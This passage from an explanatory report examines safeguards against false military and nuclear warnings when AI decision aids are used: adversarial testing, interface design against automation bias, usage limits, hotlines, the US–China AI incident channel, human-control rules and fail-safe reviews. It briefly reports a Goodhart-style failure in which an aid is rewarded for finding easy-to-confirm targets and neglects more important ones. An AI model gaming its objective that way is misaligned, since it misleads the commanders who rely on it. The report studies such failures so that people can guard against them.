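Engineers therefore simulate rare events. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that this works best for missiles, tanks and aircraft, because engineers understand the physics and can check the simulation against real trials. Nobody can run comparable trials to check a simulation of a leader's decision to attack. Realistic simulations can also be mistaken for real attacks, as in 1979, when test data simulating an attack reached NORAD's live display.

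A team that did not build the system should test whether it can be deceived, by trying to make an attack look routine and routine activity look like an attack. Evaluators record which inputs an opponent could influence and how much the output changes as a result. The team should change its methods between tests and keep some of them from the developers, who might otherwise tune the system to pass a familiar test. Igloo White shows why such testing is needed, but armed forces rarely publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works. Even a good test helps only if someone acts on the results, and by Hawley's account the Army did not act on what its pre-war tests of Patriot had revealed.

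### What the operator sees, and when

An interface can reduce automation bias by showing the evidence behind an alarm and the source of that evidence. For a missile warning, it would show each sensor's reading, when the reading was taken and whether the other sensors should have detected the object by now. For an intelligence report, it would show the original documents and a record of any step that a language model performed. In the Chinese ship case, officials found the error once they looked into how the analyst had produced the report.

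Raw evidence is useful only if people can read it in time. Operators on the Vincennes had the right altitude readings but had to work out from them that the airliner was climbing. An arrow marked "climbing" would probably have been more useful, even though it is further from the raw data. The best design may therefore show a few simple facts from each sensor and let operators open the full data in one step.

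An interface can also show evidence against an alarm. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, proposes an algorithm that could give leaders strong evidence that a nuclear alert was false. This might help people who already expect an attack, but the algorithm would be very hard to train because every known alert of a nuclear attack has been false. Simply listing the expected evidence that is missing avoids this problem. For example, the interface could show that the radars have detected nothing, although a missile would have come into view two minutes ago.

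The wording of a probability may also matter. Probasco and colleagues would have a system report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, rather than display a 90% chance of an uprising. This directs attention to whether the past cases resemble the present one. Including the number of cases would improve the report further, since nine out of ten is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000. Probasco and colleagues cite no experiment on this wording.

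Having an AI explain its answers can backfire as a safeguard. Probasco and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The reasons a language model gives may also differ from those that produced its answer.

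Suppose that adding explanations to a decision aid raises people's acceptance of its right advice from 80% to 90% and of its wrong advice from 30% to 50%. If the aid is right 90% of the time, then over 1,000 cases people accept 90 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. If a crisis reduces the aid's accuracy to 60%, they accept 60 more right answers and 80 more wrong ones. A test in normal conditions could therefore support adding a feature that does harm in a crisis.

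Asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's has better support. In a study published in 2021, Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people make decisions about nutrition. They compared simple explanations with designs that made people think before accepting advice, including this one. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. An armed force that chose its software by user satisfaction might therefore reject the safer design.

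The military evidence for having people answer before they see advice is only indirect. People in the aircraft-recognition experiments did this, and they followed wrong advice far less often than Skitka's students, who saw the monitor's instruction first. But her students were also doing other tasks at the same time, so answering first may explain little of the difference. Answering first could also make people cling to a wrong answer and reject good advice. It also takes time, and the Patriot crew had very little.

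### Limits on what an aid is for

Probasco and colleagues argue that commanders should also restrict where they use a decision aid. A 2025 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes nearly the same limits, which fall into three groups:

- **Scope.** Users should know which tasks and conditions testers have covered. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land relies on well-understood physics, but predicting an enemy's decision does not. A general-purpose chatbot is a particular concern, because users can easily give it tasks that nobody has tested.
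- **Data.** The training data must support the conclusion. One sensor that sends far more data than the others can distort the picture, and opponents hide what matters most. Uprisings number in the hundreds at most, far fewer than the examples available to weather forecasters.
- **Human use.** Commanders should judge the person and the software as one system. Automation bias can affect the person, and an organisation may use the software's speed as a reason to cut staff or checking time.

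Both works recommend the same five measures. Commanders should set conditions for using an aid and withdraw it when those conditions change. Operators should train and qualify on it, and those involved in lethal decisions should take examinations. Units should be certified regularly, have an officer responsible for AI safety, and record errors and harms. Probasco and colleagues note that all five concern people, not technology.

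The first measure is the most relevant to a crisis, because it would require someone to decide in advance when peacetime test results stop applying. Probasco and colleagues compare it to rules of engagement, which commanders already adjust as a situation develops. The comparison is sensible, but neither work reports a trial of any of the five measures. Withdrawing an aid in a crisis would also be hard if the crew depended on it.

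*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) raises a stronger objection to the test results themselves. It argues that a reliability figure suits a tool that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can check the answer and retrain the model, but is much less informative about a tool that plans operations or judges an enemy's intentions. A plan may fail and still have been the best one available, or succeed by coincidence. Pfaff would instead assess whether the people and software together represent the situation well, produce plausible explanations and correct themselves over repeated decisions.

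Pfaff's argument is weaker for forecasts that people make often and can score, such as those of VIEWS and Raven Sentry. It is much stronger for a claim that a particular government is about to launch a nuclear attack, because there are no similar cases to score. But his alternative is also hard to apply there, because it relies on feedback from one decision to the next, and a leader deciding whether to launch may make only one such decision. His article is a commentary and reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that commanders who assessed fit would notice a misleading aid any sooner.

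## Organisational safeguards and the evidence for them

An armed force can also change how its people report, argue, wait and talk to the other side, without changing its software. Hardly anyone has tested these organisational safeguards in an experiment. Governments have tried some of them, and outsiders could see roughly what happened. The case for others rests on an analogy with a field such as aviation, and several are supported only by argument.

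### Rewarding accurate reports

The KGB praised its London office for alarming reports and received more of them. Rewarding accurate reports instead is a flawed remedy because attacks are so rare. An officer who writes "no sign of an attack" every two weeks will probably be right for his whole career even if he never checks, so his record of accuracy is also a bad proxy to base promotions on.

It makes more sense to reward things the officer controls, such as naming the source, giving the ordinary explanation alongside the alarming one, and correcting earlier reports. Under those rules the London office could still have reported the blood donor campaign, but it would have had to add that this was a public appeal and say how often such appeals took place.

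The evidence for protecting people who report their own mistakes is mostly by analogy. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation. The programme has received well over a million reports. Safety researchers also describe a sailor on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. His commanders diverted airborne aircraft until the crew found the tool, and commended him the next day. The analogy is weaker for judgements about a foreign government's intentions, because nobody may ever find out whether an officer judged them correctly, whereas a crew can find a lost tool within hours.

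Canada provides limited evidence that an intelligence service can score its analysts on questions that events settle. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with what happened, and found them well calibrated, if slightly too cautious. Such scoring could not have shown whether RYAN would detect a real attack, because none came.

### Several scenarios instead of one verdict

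American analysts were too certain about the 1983 war scare. Two estimates in 1984 stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the evidence had never justified such certainty. In 1990 it proposed that, for the gravest questions, analysts set out each major interpretation, give it a rough probability, and assess the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

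The board suggested three scenarios for the war scare but put no numbers on them. The numbers here are invented to show the method.

| Scenario | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders spread propaganda to slow the American arms build-up | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Factions in the Kremlin exaggerated the threat for their own ends | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
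| Soviet leaders really feared a first strike | 10% | 50 | 5 |

The least likely scenario deserves the most attention here. An estimate like this would have helped the officers in charge of Able Archer, who noticed that parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert and did nothing in response. The board judged their inaction correct, but wrote that they had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

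The board's two weights leave out the harm of acting on a scenario that turns out to be false. Washington could tone down an exercise in case the Soviet fear was real, and would lose little if the fear was propaganda. But Moscow could apply the same method to an American attack, an unlikely but disastrous scenario, and conclude that it should put its nuclear forces on alert. Andropov's order not to miss an attack was close to that reasoning.

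The board's case rests on one episode, and the closest experiment is discouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned a standard technique for weighing competing hypotheses with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained group was slightly less accurate. Correcting the analysts' inconsistent probabilities and then averaging several people's answers improved accuracy substantially. The experiment does not directly test the board's advice, because the technique did not consider how serious each error would be, which was the board's main concern.

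### Offices whose job is to disagree

The board did not want "competitive analyses", in which rival institutions argue against each other. By contrast, Israeli military intelligence had set up a small devil's-advocate office to attack the prevailing assessment after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel even though its intelligence service had seen their armies assemble. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, described in 2007 how the office's staff write papers arguing the opposite case and send them directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise cannot block the papers.

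The office existed in 2023 but did not prevent another surprise. Israeli media later reported that its head had warned senior officers in September that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. If that is right, the office did its job but the warning had no effect. A signals intelligence analyst, who had no duty to disagree with anyone, had also warned in July that a Hamas exercise resembled the group's invasion plan. According to *The New York Times*, a colonel dismissed her scenario as imaginary.

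One reason to discount a devil's advocate is that he always disagrees. If a devil's advocate office objected to 95% of assessments in ordinary times and 99% before a surprise attack, its objection would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.04 and would give a commander almost no evidence of an attack. If it objected to only 10% of assessments in ordinary times and 50% before an attack, the ratio would be 5. In a related 2001 experiment with small groups, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one who was playing devil's advocate.

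Devil's-advocate offices have been used in practice, for half a century in Israel's case, but their record is not impressive. The record is also incomplete, because outsiders know about the surprises but don't know how often an office corrected a bad assessment.

### Measures that are harder to manipulate

CNA, which wrote about manipulated measures in general, offers advice that a warning service could adapt:

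- Use data that the organisation being measured did not produce.
- Collect some data secretly, or after the activity is over.
- Measure all the relevant characteristics instead of a few.
- Change the measures at random over time.
- Have a red team try to cheat a measure before anyone adopts it.

The first of these would have suited RYAN. Before praising the London office for its report on blood donors, headquarters could have asked someone outside that office how significant the donor campaign was. Changing the measures is harder, because an analyst needs years of counts from the same indicator to know what is normal. A service could instead keep its list of indicators fixed and vary only which ones it rewards. CNA supports its advice with an argument and cases such as body counts in the Vietnam War, but cites no trial in a warning service.

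Machine-written text needs its own rule, because readers in the Chinese ship case could not tell that a chatbot had produced the claim. American intelligence rules already require analysts to describe their sources and anything that affects the sources' quality. The new rule could require each report to record which steps a language model performed and whether a person then checked the result against the original documents.

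The evidence on whether readers would use such a mark is indirect. West Point cadets followed an adviser's suggestions less often when they knew it was still being tested, but knowing this made little difference to the public. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false social media headlines made people more inclined to believe the unmarked ones. A false claim that an analyst forgot to mark might gain credibility in the same way. If nine reports in ten carry the same "AI-assisted" mark, readers will stop noticing it, so a record of which steps used AI would be more useful. Analysts will also leave the mark off if commanders ignore every report that has one.

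### Decision time and alert levels

Better reports help little if a leader has only three minutes to read them. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, a false alarm of a submarine attack has about a 40% chance of still being unresolved at the deadline. Ten more minutes would cut that chance to about 2%. This estimate depends on alarms resolving at a steady rate, but some might need evidence that never arrives.

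A government can gain time by planning to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so that no one has to fire on a warning. It can also lower the alert level, so that its forces need hours or days to fire. Britain has kept its patrolling submarine at several days' notice to fire since 1998. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps.

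None of these countries was attacked while its forces were on lower alert, but this is weak evidence that lower alert is safe, because none was attacked at higher alert either. The main objection is that forces that take longer to launch may tempt an opponent to strike first. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2010, the government's statement of nuclear policy, rejected lower alert rates because an adversary might attack before the missiles were ready again. If both sides rushed to put their forces back on alert, they could also set off each other's warning indicators when both governments were most nervous.

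This disagreement is mostly about submarines, because a government that doubts its submarines would survive a first strike cannot easily wait. Changing the plan leaves the missiles on alert, so there is no race to return them to alert, but an opponent cannot verify the change. Both sides rely on arguments about what a frightened leader would do.

Lower alert can also leave leaders with fewer options. In June 1980 crews started the bombers' engines, a reversible response that is not available within minutes when the bombers are off alert. Without it, leaders may feel they must choose between launching missiles and doing nothing.

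### Notifications, hotlines and shared data

States can also prevent some false alarms by announcing launches in advance. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile test launches, including the planned launch and impact areas. Russia and China have had their own launch notification agreement since 2009. A 1971 American-Soviet agreement requires each side to tell the other at once if its warning system detects unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war.

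Governments have exchanged launch notifications for decades, so this safeguard has one of the better records of use. Officers can also check a notice against radar. A government planning a surprise attack could announce a test as cover, but radar would soon show if fifty missiles were flying elsewhere instead of one along the stated path. The notice must also reach the radar crews. Norway had reportedly told Russia about its research rocket weeks before the launch in January 1995, but the crews still raised an alarm.

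The 1988 agreement is separate from New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arms, which expired in February 2026. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement despite suspending its participation in New START. China has no comparable agreement with the United States, though it gave some notice before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024.

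A hotline is useful for explaining actions the other side can already see. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. An attacker could have sent the same message, but Soviet forces nearby could check it by watching where the aircraft went.

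A hotline also depends on the other side answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. This evidence also comes from actual use, and it suggests that hotlines work when both governments want to reduce tensions.

The most ambitious idea was to share warning data. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would monitor missile launch data from both countries' systems together. The centre never opened. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed the project, and relations then got worse. Russian officers had joined Americans in Colorado for a short trial around New Year 2000, in case the date change disrupted their computers. The trial showed that such a centre could operate for a few weeks in a calm period.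 But Russian officers might be most likely to distrust American data in a crisis, when they would need it most.

By late 2026 governments had promised more talks on nuclear risk but few new measures. In a joint declaration on 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The declaration does not mention AI, warning systems or launch notification. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that it gives no deadline or format for the dialogue.

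### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their officials had just held a first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The White House announced the channel on 25 September and China's State Council confirmed it the next day in nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This work may prove more relevant to a false warning than the AI incident channel.

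The channel did not seem to be working two months later. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the coming meeting in Shenzhen to advance the wider dialogue. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese summary of that meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Neither government announced that the channel had opened.

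The two announcements do not define an incident either. This matters because, in the Chinese ship case, American officials learned that a chatbot was involved only shortly before the planned boarding, so for most of the episode they did not know they had an AI incident to report. A channel helps only if a government can recognise its own error in time, which is another reason to mark machine-written text.

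The case for the channel therefore rests on argument and an analogy with nuclear hotlines. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had argued in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a light but formal notification system was relatively achievable. The September agreement showed they were right about the politics. There is no record yet of whether such messages would arrive in time or be believed.

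### Rules on human control

Governments have also promised to limit what AI may decide. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the American review of 2022 was probably the first official nuclear strategy to do so. The review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment, and Presidents Biden and Xi issued a simpler statement in 2024. Congress added a statement of policy to the defence act for 2025.

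The newest understanding is the least definite. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

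| Rule | What it reserves for people | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions | Yes, through the word "informing", but it sets no standard |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | Positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | No, apart from checking that orders are genuine |
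| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Involvement in major military operations | Not as Bessent described it |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Judgement over the use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways |

Most of these rules govern the final decision, but a misleading proxy distorts the information on which that decision is based. A president who launches because a screen shows a 91% chance of attack has satisfied every rule about who decides. Even the 2022 wording would allow software to merge all the sensor data if an officer approved the result. Chris McGuire, who worked on that wording, told ChinaTalk that a total ban on AI would be "profoundly wrong" because AI would greatly improve early warning.

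In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe the same gap in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The directive applies to weapons that select or engage targets, but not to software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action. Among other failures, they worry about a Goodhart-style one in which developers accidentally reward an aid for finding targets that are easy to confirm, and the aid neglects more important ones. They want the directive to make a named person accountable for each engagement that involves an AI recommendation, and to require careful human review of each target an AI generates.

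Their memo is an argument rather than a study, and the experiment in which Mosier, Skitka and Heers made pilots accountable does not support its first proposal, naming a responsible person. Naming someone may still help investigators afterwards. Careful review is more promising, but only if commanders allow time for it. The American defence act for 2026 provides for a common framework for assessing AI models, which could eventually cover some decision aids.

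In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross explicitly requires that users have enough time to deliberate. They should also be able to understand and challenge an aid's output and check it against another source. The committee notes that software can merge several steps that people used to perform into one recommendation, which the user can only approve or reject. It also cites "tactical patience", the practice of slowing down an operation to avoid civilian deaths, which US Army guidance recommends.

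Ground forces have a record of using tactical patience in operations where a patrol can often wait. Missile warning is only loosely analogous, since the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide. The committee's advice fits strategic warning better, because analysts there usually have days.

### Fail-safe reviews

Rules about AI are hard to apply when people don't know where it is being used. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, proposes using fail-safe reviews to find out. These are independent, periodic examinations of how a country might use nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, and Congress ordered another in the defence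 act for 2022.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It adds that people who build advanced AI and nuclear operators rarely understand each other's fields, so a review would need both groups.

Reviewers conducting a fail-safe review of AI systems could investigate questions that outsiders can't answer about most of the cases in this field. They could check whether a chatbot's conclusion can reach NORAD as "strategic intelligence", and whether two supposedly independent warnings depend on the same model. They could also find out which scores developers used to choose a classifier and who last changed its threshold. Ordinary fail-safe reviews have a record of use, though most of their findings are secret. The AI version has no such record yet,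 so the case for it rests on argument.

### Whether safeguards cause accidents

Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding safeguards can create new ways to fail. He built on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to recover, both of which are true of nuclear warning.

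One of Sagan's best examples is a safeguard against false alarms that could itself have caused one. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near the radar at Thule, in Greenland. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could look and report whether an attack had destroyed it. This reportedly helped in November 1961, when an equipment failure in Colorado cut the lines to several warning sites at once. But in January 1968 a bomber on this duty, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. If the bomber had hit the radar, headquarters could have lost contact with the base and the aircraft together, much as it would in an attack.

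A second example comes from the last day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, 28 October 1962. The Air Force had hurriedly turned an extra radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to improve warning of a missile attack. Its operators mistakenly reported a launch towards Florida because someone was running a test tape of an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

Sagan later described three ways in which added safeguards can fail to make a system safer, and the evidence on warning systems fits all three to some extent. The safeguards may share a cause of failure, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. People may check less because they expect someone else to check, which may be one reason Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone. An organisation may also take more risks because it feels protected. For example, a government that trusts two confirming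 sensors might adopt launch on warning, and then be worse off than with one sensor and a policy of waiting.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied with studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. On aircraft carriers they saw people constantly watch one another's work, train continually and pass authority to whoever knew most about a problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations without being punished if he turned out to be wrong. Extra checks did seem to prevent accidents in these organisations. La Porte also objected that his group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident.

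Carrier crews launch and land aircraft many times a day, so they soon find out which habits are dangerous. A warning centre gets similar practice with false alarms, which it can investigate one by one, but none with a real nuclear attack. Secrecy and blame also hinder learning. Petrov's reprimand was nearly the opposite of what happened to the sailor who lost his tool. The carrier research is therefore good evidence for rewarding honest reports, but weaker evidence that a warning service will learn from its mistakes as a carrier crew does.

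Sagan's argument also applies more strongly to safeguards that add a part that can fail, such as a second sensor, a monitoring aircraft or an AI that checks another AI. A longer decision time gives people a chance to notice that a part has failed, without adding another. Lower alert levels should help in the same way, unless both sides rush to raise them again in a crisis.
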